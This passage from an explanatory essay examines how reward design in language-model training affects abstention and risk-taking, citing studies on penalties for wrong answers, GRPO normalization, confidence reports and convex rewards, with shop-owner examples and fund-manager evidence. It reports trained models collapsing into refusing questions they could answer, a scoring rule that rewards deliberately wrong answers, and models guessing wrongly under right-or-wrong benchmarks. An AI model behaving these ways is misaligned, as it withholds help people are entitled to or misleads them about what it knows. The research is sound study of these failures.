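Larger penalties had little effect on the models' behavior. On grade-school arithmetic, the models rarely abstained, and their error rates barely changed as the penalty rose. On 1,273 medical questions, none of the 11 models ever abstained, although they got between 6% and 36% of the answers wrong. With a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. In one arithmetic transcript, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous, drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply, and then gave a wrong number.

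Graduate-level science questions were a partial exception. When the stated penalty went from none to 100, abstentions rose from 4.9% to 20.8% for GPT-4o and from 1.6% to 10.9% for DeepSeek's chat model. These models are well behind today's, so the test is better evidence of how developers trained models in 2025 than of what prompting can achieve now.

### Penalties near λ = 1

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward with λ fixed at 1 and trained models on factual questions with ordinary GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation. When the Llama 3.1 8B model could consult retrieved documents, training cut its wrong answers on the CRAG benchmark from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%.

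For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same model with a reward of −1 for abstaining as well as for errors. It almost never abstained. It got more questions right (60.3%) but got 39.5% wrong. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, it was wrong nearly every time, while the model with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on 15.5%.

A developer can also leave the penalty at 1 and change the reward for abstaining, r. An answer with probability q of being correct then earns 2q − 1 on average, so the threshold for answering is q = (1 + r)/2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tried several values of r on medical exam questions with two small models.

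| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Threshold | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen 4B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

The Granite model goes from hardly ever abstaining to always abstaining within a narrow range of rewards. Before training, it answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, and the Qwen model answered 67.5% correctly. Granite's change therefore comes roughly where the threshold passes its average accuracy, while Qwen's accuracy is above every threshold in the table. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

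Jha and colleagues also ran into the opposite problem, a model that almost never abstained. On open-ended maths problems, the untrained Granite model said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time. After reinforcement learning with r = −0.25, it didn't abstain at all, because a policy can't learn that abstaining is beneficial if it never tries it. The model did abstain when the researchers first trained it on examples that contained abstentions, but this also made it less accurate.

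### How training can end in refusing everything

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) offers an explanation for such extreme caution. It proves that, under certain conditions, gradient training drives a model towards refusing all questions, including those it should answer.

The argument starts with a model that first decides whether to answer. Let s be its probability of answering and v the adjustable score behind that probability, so that s = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Write m for the mean reward of answering, (1 + λ)q − λ. The policy's mean reward on this question is then s·m. As before, the average push on v is the answer's probability times its lead over that mean, s · (m − s·m), or

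s(1 − s) · m

This push almost disappears when the model nearly always answers or nearly always abstains. At s = 0.5, the factor s(1 − s) is 0.25, and at s = 0.001 it is about 0.001.

One might expect the KL penalty to pull the model back from such extremes. But its pull on v contains the same factor. If v₀ is the starting model's score, the two forces add up to

s(1 − s) · [ m − β(v − v₀) ]

As the model stops answering, the reward and the penalty both lose their grip on v.

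Vanishing pushes alone don't cause the collapse. If every question had its own v, each v would move until the bracket was zero, at v₀ + m/β. With a small β, the model would end up answering the questions it should and abstaining on the rest, as the closed-form policy for the KL penalty also predicts.

A larger penalty for errors can stop a model from answering even questions it would usually get right. Suppose λ = 4.5, so the threshold for answering is q = 0.82. Half of the questions are easy, with q = 0.9, and half are hard, with q = 0.2. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. If the model can't yet tell them apart well, training mostly adjusts its general tendency to answer. The average of the two rewards is −1.475, so this tendency falls, and the model stops answering both kinds of question.

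To recover, the model would have to learn to distinguish more sharply between easy and hard questions. But it now answers so rarely that every update in that direction is tiny. Che and colleagues show that the model can recover, but that this can take an extremely long time.

A developer watching the training curve would see only steady improvement as the model in this example stopped answering questions. If the model starts out answering 88% of questions, its mean reward is about −1.3. This rises towards zero as the model answers less, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it stays finite even when the model refuses everything. The divergence between total refusal and this starting model is about 2.1, so the penalty at β = 0.01 is 0.02 points, while refusing everything raises the mean reward by 1.3.

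Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse. Answering every question must lose points on average, the questions must share a limited internal signal of confidence, and the model must be able to abstain during training. In their analysis, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. The first condition is easy to meet on difficult material. They calculate that at least 33 leading models scored below zero on a 2025 test of factual knowledge, even at λ = 1.

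They then tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of short trivia questions where answering every question would lose points. The model's first word committed it to answering or refusing. They trained it with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% of these questions right, so it still had the knowledge to answer them. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. By the end of the main run, the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty were both close to zero.

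A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, then partly recovered. Its median probability of answering the easy questions returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65.

The theory fits the logic puzzles fairly well. At an accuracy of about 85%, answering every puzzle stops being worthwhile between λ = 5 and λ = 6. The models with λ up to 5 had no crisis, the λ = 10 model had one and recovered, and the λ = 20 model stayed collapsed. Those runs had no KL penalty, but the fading reward gradient would be enough on its own. The theory also fits Granite's sudden change on the medical questions.

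Other results show that a model doesn't always collapse when answering loses points on average. On MATH at λ = 10, answering everything would lose about 0.26 points per problem, but the model still answered two thirds of the problems. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its training questions, some with retrieved documents, may have been easy enough that answering gained points on average. This explanation is less convincing for the tests without retrieval, where the untrained Qwen model got only 30.6% of the CRAG questions right and the trained one still answered a third of them.

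One possible reason is that the surviving models reason before they abstain. They can decide based on whether their reasoning reached a clear result, which may separate easy from hard questions much better than deciding at the first word. Che and colleagues didn't test refusals that come later in a response.

Rated advice could meet the same conditions. If harsh ratings make risky recommendations score worse than safe ones on average across all requests, training might suppress risky recommendations in general, including those with good enough odds to earn the higher mean rating. The mean-rating rule describes the policy that training favours in the long run, but a real run may get stuck at a more cautious one.

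### How group normalization erases λ

The division by the standard deviation in GRPO can cause the opposite error and make a model less cautious than its reward justifies. Take a group of G attempts at one question in which a single attempt answers and the others abstain. As with the lone contract bid in the shop owner's group of four, the size of the gap cancels in the division, and the answer scores

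+√(G − 1) if it is right
−√(G − 1) if it is wrong

When answers are rare, a wrong answer in a group of eight scores −2.65 whether the error penalty λ is 1 or 100. The average score over right and wrong answers is (2q − 1)·√(G − 1), where q is the probability that an answer is right and G is the group size. This average is positive whenever q is above 1/2, so training behaves as if λ were 1.

With an error penalty of λ = 4.5, a model should answer only when it is more than 82% confident, but once its answers become rare, training encourages it to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. Che and colleagues show that for questions between these two confidence levels, training discourages answering if the model answers much more often than once per group and encourages it if the model answers much less often. The answer rate on these questions therefore settles at around 1/G, where G is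 the group size, so the developer's choice of G determines how often the model gives answers that lose points on average. In tests on a small trained component attached to a frozen language model, training had the same effect on rare answers for λ = 1, 4 and 9.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sizes of the rewards cancel in any group with just two different rewards, not only when answers are rare. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions still reflect the size of the penalty, and in the paper's training runs such groups were rare and became rarer.

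This doesn't affect TruthRL, where λ was already 1. It should also affect detailed ratings less, because a group of runs with several different profits and losses seldom has only two distinct ratings. It would fully affect an app that collects only a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

To prevent the collapse, Che and colleagues propose taking the option to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns

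α · (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on being correct. The last part is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. After training, the developer picks a λ and has the system withhold any answer whose reported confidence is below λ/(1 + λ).

The average push on the reported probability c is 2(q − c), so training moves c towards the true probability q from either side. The push does not vanish just because the model is very unsure, and the model never stops producing answers to learn from.

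Without the reward for correct answers, the Brier score would encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, but it could score 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0. With a reward of α = 2 for a correct answer, the honest attempt scores 1.39 on average and the deliberate failure still scores 1. Che and colleagues prove that any α above 1 is enough for greater accuracy to raise the expected score at every level of confidence.

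In simulations at λ = 4.5, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions when the confidence signal was strong. The model trained to abstain answered none, while the one trained to report confidence answered 44.2%. With real language models, the share of questions answered rose during training from 47% to about 80% for the small model and ended at 98% for the larger one. However, the researchers used a simple trained probe to read confidence from the models' internal activity, so they haven't shown that the method works when a model states its confidence in words.

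A comparison by Mohamadi and colleagues is less favourable to confidence reports. They trained a model on MATH with RLCR, an earlier method that also combines correctness with a Brier-style score, and withheld answers whose reported confidence was below the threshold for each λ. At λ = 1, this model did almost as well as the one trained to abstain with Reinforced Hesitation. At λ = 10, it got only 42.7% of the problems right, compared with 62.9% for the Reinforced Hesitation model, and the two had nearly the same error rate.

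The reason may be partly mechanical. In their own experiments, He and colleagues found that an RLCR model stated its confidence only in tenths. If the MATH model did too, a threshold of 0.91 would have withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 1. Confidence reports avoid the collapse, but they are only as useful as they are precise near the threshold. A high λ puts that threshold where small errors in confidence matter most.

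### One model for many penalties

A model trained with one λ has one attitude to risk. He and colleagues set out to train a single model whose caution users can adjust. The user writes a confidence target p in the prompt, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above p. Solving p = λ/(1 + λ) for the penalty gives

λ(p) = p/(1 − p)

so a target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9.

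Earlier attempts had mostly failed. One used GRPO with this reward, and its models behaved the same at every target. He et al. attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which removes the differences between penalties that the model is supposed to learn from. Mohamadi et al. had left out the division, but their model responded only weakly to the penalty. When they stated λ in the prompt during training on MATH, the abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between λ = 0 and λ = 10, compared with 34 points for separately trained models.

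He et al. leave out the division and also adjust for very large penalties. As p approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, so a few errors at high targets can dominate training. To prevent this, they multiply all three rewards by (1 − p)^b. This scales the gain and the loss equally, so it doesn't change the threshold, and with b = 1 no penalty can exceed 1. They raise b gradually from 0 to 1 so that the large early penalties teach the model to distinguish the targets and the smaller later ones don't destabilize it.

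The resulting 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and about 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers put the division back, the responses to different targets became almost identical again, which is good evidence for their explanation. The results also show that one model can switch between several risk attitudes depending on the target it is given.

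The model doesn't always meet its targets. It reached 81% when 90% was requested. On SimpleQA, a test of little-known facts, even a 30-billion-parameter version fell short by an average of 37 percentage points. The rule depends on the model accurately estimating its chance of being right, and neither version seems to have done so on SimpleQA.

### Penalizing needless abstention

All of these rewards treat abstaining the same whether or not the question had an answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) instead mix ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, such as a maths problem that never defines one of its variables. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. On an unanswerable one, "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explains what is missing.

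The penalty for needless abstention changes how sure the model must be before it abstains. Let u be the probability that a question is unanswerable, q the chance of a correct answer if it is answerable, and k the penalty. A model that can always explain what is missing does better by abstaining when

u > (q + k)/(1 + q + k)

For q = 0.6, this threshold is 0.375 without the penalty and 0.615 with k = 1.

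The trained 3-billion-parameter model behaved accordingly. Without the penalty, it abstained on 36.2% of the answerable questions and got 46.1% of them right. With k = 1, it abstained on 20.4% and got 57.2% right, but it identified only 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, down from 82.4%. Most of the improvement on answerable questions appeared by k = 0.5, where the model abstained on 22.8% and got 57.1% right.

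## When does a reward that favours big wins make the policy gamble?

A rating curve that steepens as outcomes improve is convex, and it pushes the policy the opposite way from a loss penalty. Suppose only large profits impress the shop owner. She gives no points for a profit of 8 or less and one point for every unit above 8, so

g(x) = max(x − 8, 0)

The standing order always gets 0. The new product gets 2 points when it sells, which makes its mean rating 1. The contract bid gets 22 points one time in ten, so its mean rating is 2.2. Training therefore favours the bid, even though it has the lowest mean outcome of the three. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy recommends the bid with probability 0.71, the new product with 0.21 and the standing order with 0.08. Training lowers the owner's mean outcome from 2.07 to about 1.65.

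### Where convex ratings come from

Ratings can be convex even if the owner doesn't like gambling. An advisor that earns a commission on profits and pays nothing towards losses has a rating curve that never falls below zero. The mean ratings are then 2 for the safe option, 5 for the risky one and 3 for the long shot. The risky option still comes first, but the long shot now beats the safe option because failed bids cost the advisor nothing. If the commission starts only above some profit c, the risky option and the long shot tie at c = 5, and the long shot leads when c is between 5 and 30.

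Owners may also rate every outcome but add extra praise for spectacular ones. Suppose the rating equals the profit, plus k points for each unit of profit above 8. The mean ratings are then 2, 3 + k and 1.2 + 2.2k, so the long-shot bid has the highest mean once k is above 1.5. Penalising losses more heavily doesn't prevent this. If the owner also counts losses double (λ = 2), the mean ratings are 2, 1 + k and −0.6 + 2.2k, and the bid has the highest mean once k is above 1.33. A smaller bonus is enough because the loss penalty lowers the new product's mean rating slightly more than the bid's.

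Rewards for rank can have the same effect. Imagine ten shops, each with its own advisor, and a developer who rewards only the advisor whose shop earns the most. Nine advisors recommend the new product, and each shop's luck is independent. If the tenth advisor also recommends the new product, it has a 10% chance of the reward, with ties shared equally. Recommending the bid gives it a 10.2% chance, and recommending the standing order only 0.2%. With nine shops, the new product would be the better choice (11.1% against 10.4% for the bid).

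Keeping the best of many attempts favours long shots more strongly. If the owner could make N attempts and keep only the best outcome, the new product would be worth 10 − 14 · 0.5^N on average and the bid 30 − 32 · 0.9^N. The bid overtakes the product at N = 5, where the bid is worth 11.1 and the product 9.6. An extra attempt with outcome x adds x − M if it beats M, the best of the other attempts, and nothing otherwise. This contribution, max(x − M, 0), is the owner's curve with M in place of 8.

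Developers can select for gambling in this way without noticing. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an advisor, ten that always recommend the bid and ten that always recommend the standing order, and keeps the version that earns the most. If each version makes one decision, there is a 65% chance that at least one bid wins and the developer keeps a bidder. With 100 decisions per version, the chance of keeping a bidder rises to about 89%, because a bidder averages 10 wins and needs only 13 to beat the standing order, which about one bidder in five achieves. The chance of keeping a bidder falls below 5% only after about 1,000 decisions per version.

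### Pass-or-fail targets

Some rewards depend only on whether the outcome reached a target. The curve for such a reward is a step, which is neither convex nor concave, because it jumps up at the target and is flat on both sides. It can favour any of the three options, depending on where the target is.

| Target | Safe | Risky | Long shot | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Safe |
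| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Risky |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Long shot |

If outcomes are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of reaching a target T is Φ((μ − T)/σ). A larger σ raises this chance when μ is below T and lowers it when μ is above T. For example, if the mean is 3, increasing σ from 2 to 4 raises the chance of reaching a target of 5 from 0.16 to 0.31, but lowers the chance of reaching a target of 1 from 0.84 to 0.69.

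With a target of 5, training favours the new product, which happens to have the highest mean outcome. But it would favour the new product just as much if failure cost the owner 400 instead of 4, because every miss gets the same rating.

A high target also gives a weaker incentive to gamble than the convex curve does at the same β. With a target of 15 and β = 1, the probability of choosing the long shot rises only from 0.33 to 0.36, because a win earns 1 point instead of the 22 it earns under the convex curve.

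Group normalization can turn a convex curve into a step. Suppose three of the four runs in each GRPO group recommend the standing order, and the ratings start at 8. If the fourth run recommends something that fails, all four ratings are 0 and nothing changes. If its recommendation succeeds, the run gets the same normalized score whether its rating was 2 for the new product or 22 for the bid. The product succeeds five times as often as the bid, so these groups push the policy towards the product, as a target of 8 would.

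### The upper tail, and when variance describes it

We can build any convex curve made of straight pieces by adding curves of the form max(x − c, 0), with positive weights, to a straight line. The mean rating is therefore a straight-line part, which depends only on the mean outcome, plus a weighted sum of terms

E[ max(X − c, 0) ]

Each term is the average amount by which the outcome exceeds c. If c is high, only the upper tail contributes, and the severity of failures doesn't matter. If c is low, as with a floor at zero, much of the benefit of a gamble comes from not counting losses below c.

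Variance doesn't distinguish a long upper tail from a long lower one. The mirror image of the contract bid is a venture that earns 4.4 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 27.6. Both have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 9.6, but on the curve that starts at 8, the bid has a mean rating of 2.2 and its mirror image gets 0.

Mean and variance are enough if the rating curve is a parabola, or if every option's outcomes follow a normal distribution. In the normal case, the best of N attempts averages

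μ + c_N · σ

where c_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, about 0.56 for N = 2, 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100. An option with μ = 1 and σ = 2 therefore overtakes one with μ = 2 and σ = 1 at N = 4. For the contract bid and its mirror image, the same formula predicts about 16 for the best of ten. The true values are 18.8 and 4.4.

*What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) uses a weaker condition, that just the upper tail of the rewards is normal. It studies language models that generate N answers to a prompt and return the one with the highest reward. Under this condition, the expected reward of the returned answer is close to the tail's mean plus a constant times the tail's standard deviation, with an error that shrinks exponentially as N grows. A developer can therefore train for the best of many answers while sampling only a few per prompt. On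 instruction-following tasks, this method gave better best-of-N results than GRPO.

### Right-or-wrong scoring and guessing

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the scoring rule from the abstention experiments with λ = 0, so the confidence threshold for answering is also 0. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know".

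Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which admitting ignorance may still score below an answer with made-up details. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

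The proof establishes that the incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how many of a model's errors come from it. Kalai and colleagues also show that models would make some factual errors after learning to predict text, before any such scoring. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment provides stronger evidence that the scoring matters, because models abstained much more once they lost points for errors.

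As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each question and penalizing errors with the formula that He and colleagues later used in training. They want to change the established benchmarks rather than add new ones, because a model that always guesses would still score higher on the existing ones.

### Training for the best attempt

Some researchers make the reward risk-seeking on purpose. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the mean reward for each question with

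(1/η) · log E[ exp(η · r) ]

where r is the reward and η sets the risk attitude. As η approaches 0, this becomes the mean reward, and as η grows, it approaches the maximum. A negative η makes it risk-averse. For small η, it is roughly the mean plus η/2 times the variance. If rewards equal the shop's outcomes and η is 0.05, the values are 2 for the safe option, 4.2 for the risky one and 4.7 for the long shot.

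In the training program, only the score of each attempt changes. It becomes

(1/η) · ( exp(η · r) / average of exp(η · r) − 1 )

where the average is over the attempts at the same question. High rewards therefore count for more than they would on a straight curve.

Jiang and colleagues wanted to keep models from settling on familiar but mediocre solutions. In a simulation with 100 options, they started the policy near an option with a reward of 0.6, while the best option had a reward of 1. The policy stayed at 0.6 under ordinary training and with η below 4, but it found the best option with η of 4 or more. They also proved that beyond some point, a larger η slows learning.

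They then trained five language models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Compared with GRPO, their method raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by about 4 percentage points on average. Single-attempt accuracy rose by about 2 points for three of the models and stayed about the same for the other two. In one detailed comparison, 8% of problems went from never solved to sometimes solved, while 3% did the reverse. But 3% also went from always solved to only usually solved, while 1% did the reverse.

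Luck doesn't affect these rewards, so any increasing rating curve gives the highest rating to the same answers as a straight one. The exponential curve does change how widely the model searches and which questions get the most weight. At η = 2, a small improvement on a question the model solves 10% of the time counts about four times as much as the same improvement on one it solves 90% of the time. For the shop owner's decisions, where luck affects the reward, the same curve can change which advice ranks highest.

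A *risk-averse* objective can also help a model solve maths problems. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds up a model's scores over bundles of questions, gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles and ignores the highest-scoring ones. It reports better results than GRPO on both single and repeated attempts. The method shifts training towards hard questions, as Jiang and colleagues' method does despite its opposite label. Neither experiment tests how a policy treats luck.

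Training for the best of several attempts can make single attempts worse. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain why. If p is the chance of solving a question in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small increase in p raises this by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

times as much. That factor is never negative, so on any one question the two goals agree. They can conflict when a change to the model helps some questions and hurts others.

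Suppose half the questions are easy (p = 0.9), half are hard (p = 0.1), and the policy is trained to succeed within four attempts (k = 4). The factor is 0.004 for the easy questions and 2.9 for the hard ones. Now consider a change that lowers single-attempt success by 3 points on easy questions and raises it by 1 point on hard ones. Average single-attempt accuracy falls by 1 point, but the average chance of success within four attempts rises by about 1.5 points, so training would favour the change. Barakat and colleagues point to earlier experiments on code generation in which accuracy over many attempts rose while single-attempt accuracy fell.

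Gambling can be worthwhile in scientific discovery. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on a single open problem and keep only its best solution. They use the same kind of exponential objective and adjust its strength during training. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds, while their method's best program, after 25,600 attempts, took 1,203. With ordinary mean-reward training and the same search procedure, the best took 1,986, hardly better than the 2,061 without training. The comparison covers one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the alternatives.

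### Advice that a user follows once

In all these cases, somebody can check the attempts before using one, and failed attempts do little harm. The shop owner is in this position if she asks for ten advertising slogans and uses the best. Reading the other nine takes her a minute, so an advisor that writes some terrible slogans and one brilliant one is more useful to her than an advisor that writes ten decent ones.

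The contract bid is different because she has to pay for it before she knows whether it wins. The best of ten bids is worth 18.8 on average, but she would also pay for the bids that fail, so all ten together would earn only 12. Ten decisions to stock a new product would earn 30. If she follows the advice once, her bid earns 1.2 on average, and the 18.8 figure does not apply to her.

A developer can still generate ten recommendations and show her the one that a reward model scores highest. This uses differences between recommendations that are visible in advance, but it can't identify the bid that will win, because nothing in the recommendation reveals the luck. If the reward model learned from ratings that start at a profit of 8, picking the highest-scoring recommendation would only make the advisor recommend the bid more often.

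### Fund managers

Fund investors reward past results with new money, and they seem to favour big winners. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) cites 1990s studies that found flows into mutual funds to be convex in performance rank, meaning that moving up near the top of the ranking attracts more money than moving up equally far near the bottom. These investors resemble raters who judge advice by its outcome, but their reward curve gets steeper as results improve, unlike the loss-penalizing owner's.

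Such rewards can also make risk-taking depend on earlier results. Suppose the shop owner gives a thumbs-up if two decisions together earn at least 9. If the advisor first recommended the new product and it sold, the standing order guarantees the thumbs-up, while either gamble might lose it. If the product failed, the total is −4, and even a second product that sells would bring it only to 6, so only the bid can reach the target. A policy that receives the running total as input would learn to recommend the standing order after the first product sells and the bid after it fails.

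In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth-oriented mutual funds between 1976 and 1991. They found that funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility in the rest of the year more than funds that were ahead.

Later findings were mixed, and Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, traces this to a statistical bias. Sorting funds by their returns in the first half of the year also partly sorts them by risk. If the market rose, for example, the leaders would include many funds that had been unusually risky. Their risk would tend to return to normal later, making the trailing funds seem to have become riskier by comparison. After correcting for this bias, Schwarz still finds that trailing managers added risk.

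*The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* reports a similar but small effect after allowing for this return to normal. Volatility in the second half of the year was on average 0.2% higher for a fund at the bottom of the mid-year ranking than for one at the top. However, the best performers also increased their volatility, which doesn't fit the idea that leaders protect their lead. Perhaps leaders expect their rivals to gamble, in which case playing safe might not keep them in front.

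The fund studies support the prediction that rewards for rank encourage people who are behind to take risks. They are weaker evidence of how strongly a trained policy would respond. Managers can work out their incentives in advance and have careers to protect, whereas training reinforces whatever has earned high ratings.

### Forecasting contests

A forecasting contest with a single prize can reward exaggeration even if its scoring rule is proper. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance, and whoever scores best on that question wins. If all ten report 70%, each has a 10% chance of the prize. But if one of them reports 71% instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

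The others have the same incentive, so the honest forecasts don't last. In one stable outcome, seven forecasters report 100% and three report 0%, although all ten believe the event is 70% likely. The seven share a 70% chance of winning and the three share a 30% chance, so each forecaster again has a 10% chance. Nobody gains by switching sides, and anyone who returned to an honest 70% would never win.

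Over many questions, exaggerating lowers a forecaster's average score, but the prize still goes to the highest scorer. In a large field, a lucky exaggerator can finish ahead of every honest forecaster. Paying each forecaster according to their own score would remove the incentive to exaggerate.

Extreme forecasts alone don't prove that a model learned from such a contest. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that training on outcomes for long enough can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, even without a prize for rank. Bereket and Leskovec found that group normalization can also produce extreme forecasts.

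## What changes when raters can see how the rejected option turned out?

The shop owner can compare her result with what the rejected option would have earned, if she finds out. When she stocks the new product and it doesn't sell, she knows she gave up the 2 that the standing order would certainly have earned. When she fills the standing order instead, she may never learn whether the product would have sold.

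That protects cautious advice. If the product would have sold, filling the standing order cost her 8, but she can't mark the advisor down for a missed profit she doesn't know about. She can mark the advisor down if she sees the same product sell at a shop across the street.

### Why hidden results favour caution

Suppose the advisor chooses only between the standing order and the new product. The owner rates each choice by its margin, which is her result minus the rejected option's result, and multiplies negative margins by λ. Stocking the product gets a rating of 8 if it sells and −6λ if it doesn't, for a mean of 4 − 3λ.

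If she can't see how the product would have done when she fills the standing order, she has no margin to rate, so we assume she gives a neutral 0. Training then favours the standing order whenever λ is above 4/3, as it did when her reference point was a profit of 2. If she can see it, she rates the standing order −8λ when the product would have sold and 6 when it wouldn't have, for a mean of 3 − 4λ. With λ = 2, the product's mean rating is −2 in both cases, but the standing order's falls from 0 to −5, so training now favours the product.

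It does so for any positive λ. Let D be the product's margin over the standing order, and split it into a gain and a loss as before. The standing order gains whatever the product loses, so the mean ratings are

Product: E[gain] − λ · E[loss]
Standing order: E[loss] − λ · E[gain]

and the product leads by (1 + λ) · E[D]. The sign depends only on which option earns more on average. Harshness about losses therefore doesn't make the policy cautious if the owner always sees both results and is equally harsh about missed gains.

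In practice, she might see the rejected product's result only sometimes. At λ = 2, the product scores higher if she sees its result more than 40% of the time.

Her ratings also depend on which results she hears about, and people talk about winning bids more than failed ones. Suppose the choice is between the standing order and the contract bid, λ is 1, and she hears about a rejected bid only if it would have won. The mean rating is then −2.8 for the standing order and −0.8 for the bid, so training favours the bid even though it earns 0.8 less on average.

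### Blame for a missed win

Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini found in *Why Blame?* (2013) that people blame others for missed wins. In each of ten rounds, an agent chose between a sure amount and a lottery on behalf of a principal, who kept the proceeds. One round offered $10 for certain or an even chance of $20. The experimenter then threw a four-sided die in front of everyone, so the principal learned the lottery's result whichever option the agent had chosen. The principal could then divide up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the agent and another agent picked at random. Principals couldn't keep any of it, and they met a new agent in every round, so they had nothing to gain from paying more or less.

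The 114 principals blamed agents for the lottery's result whichever option the agents had chosen. When the agent chose the sure option, the lottery didn't affect the principal's income, but principals still paid the agent $1.67 less if the lottery had won than if it had lost. When the agent chose the lottery, they paid $4.42 less if it lost than if it won, on top of the effect of the money itself. They also paid about 50 cents more for each dollar by which the chosen option was better on average than the other.

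Principals who paid their agent less tended to give more to the other agent, so a bad mood doesn't explain the blame. The fact that blame was free doesn't explain it either. In two further versions, principals paid out of their own pockets, at $1 or 33 cents per dollar given. The gap after a sure choice shrank to $0.79 and $1.07, but it was still there after 25 rounds.

For the round with $10 or an even chance of $20, the regression for the main experiment implies roughly these payments to the agent:

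| Agent's choice | Lottery wins | Lottery loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | $12.50 | $4.00 | $8.30 |
| Sure amount | $8.00 | $9.60 | $8.80 |

In Gurdal and colleagues' experiment, the sure amount and the lottery are both worth $10 on average, but agents do slightly better by choosing the sure amount. Principals punished a missed win much less than an actual loss. Similarly, in Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment, the rejected option's result affected ratings only about half as much as the chosen option's. Letting raters see the rejected option's result may therefore weaken a bias towards caution without removing it. Gurdal and colleagues' experiment leaves unclear how much it weakens the bias, because principals always saw the lottery's result.

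### A habit suited to hidden effort

Gurdal and colleagues suggest that principals hold agents responsible for the roll of a die out of habit, because in everyday situations they can't see how much effort somebody put into a decision. *Why Blame?*, a University of Melbourne summary for general readers, explains that when a rejected venture does well, it was probably more promising than it looked, and an agent who had studied it more carefully might have chosen it.

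Gurdal and colleagues worked out the best contract for a principal whose agent can secretly research the lottery before choosing. The contract pays the agent only when the chosen option does better than the rejected one, because an agent paid for the choice alone could collect the money without doing any research. It pays more for picking a winning lottery when a win was unlikely. If the chance of winning is 25%, the agent gets three times as much for choosing the lottery when it wins as for avoiding it when it loses. Payments in the main experiment followed this pattern to some extent, but the evidence was much weaker when principals spent their own money.

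This explanation has a difficulty. Gurdal and colleagues expected the habit to fade as principals got used to a situation with no hidden effort, but over 25 rounds it became, if anything, slightly stronger. That result is consistent with either a persistent habit or a simple bias.

Whether it helps to mark down an AI advisor for a missed win depends on what the advisor could have found out. If it could have looked up how the new product was selling in other towns, the lower rating encourages it to look next time. But if nobody could have known more than the odds, the lower rating only makes the advisor's score depend on the rejected option's luck as well as the chosen option's.

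### A worse option that usually wins

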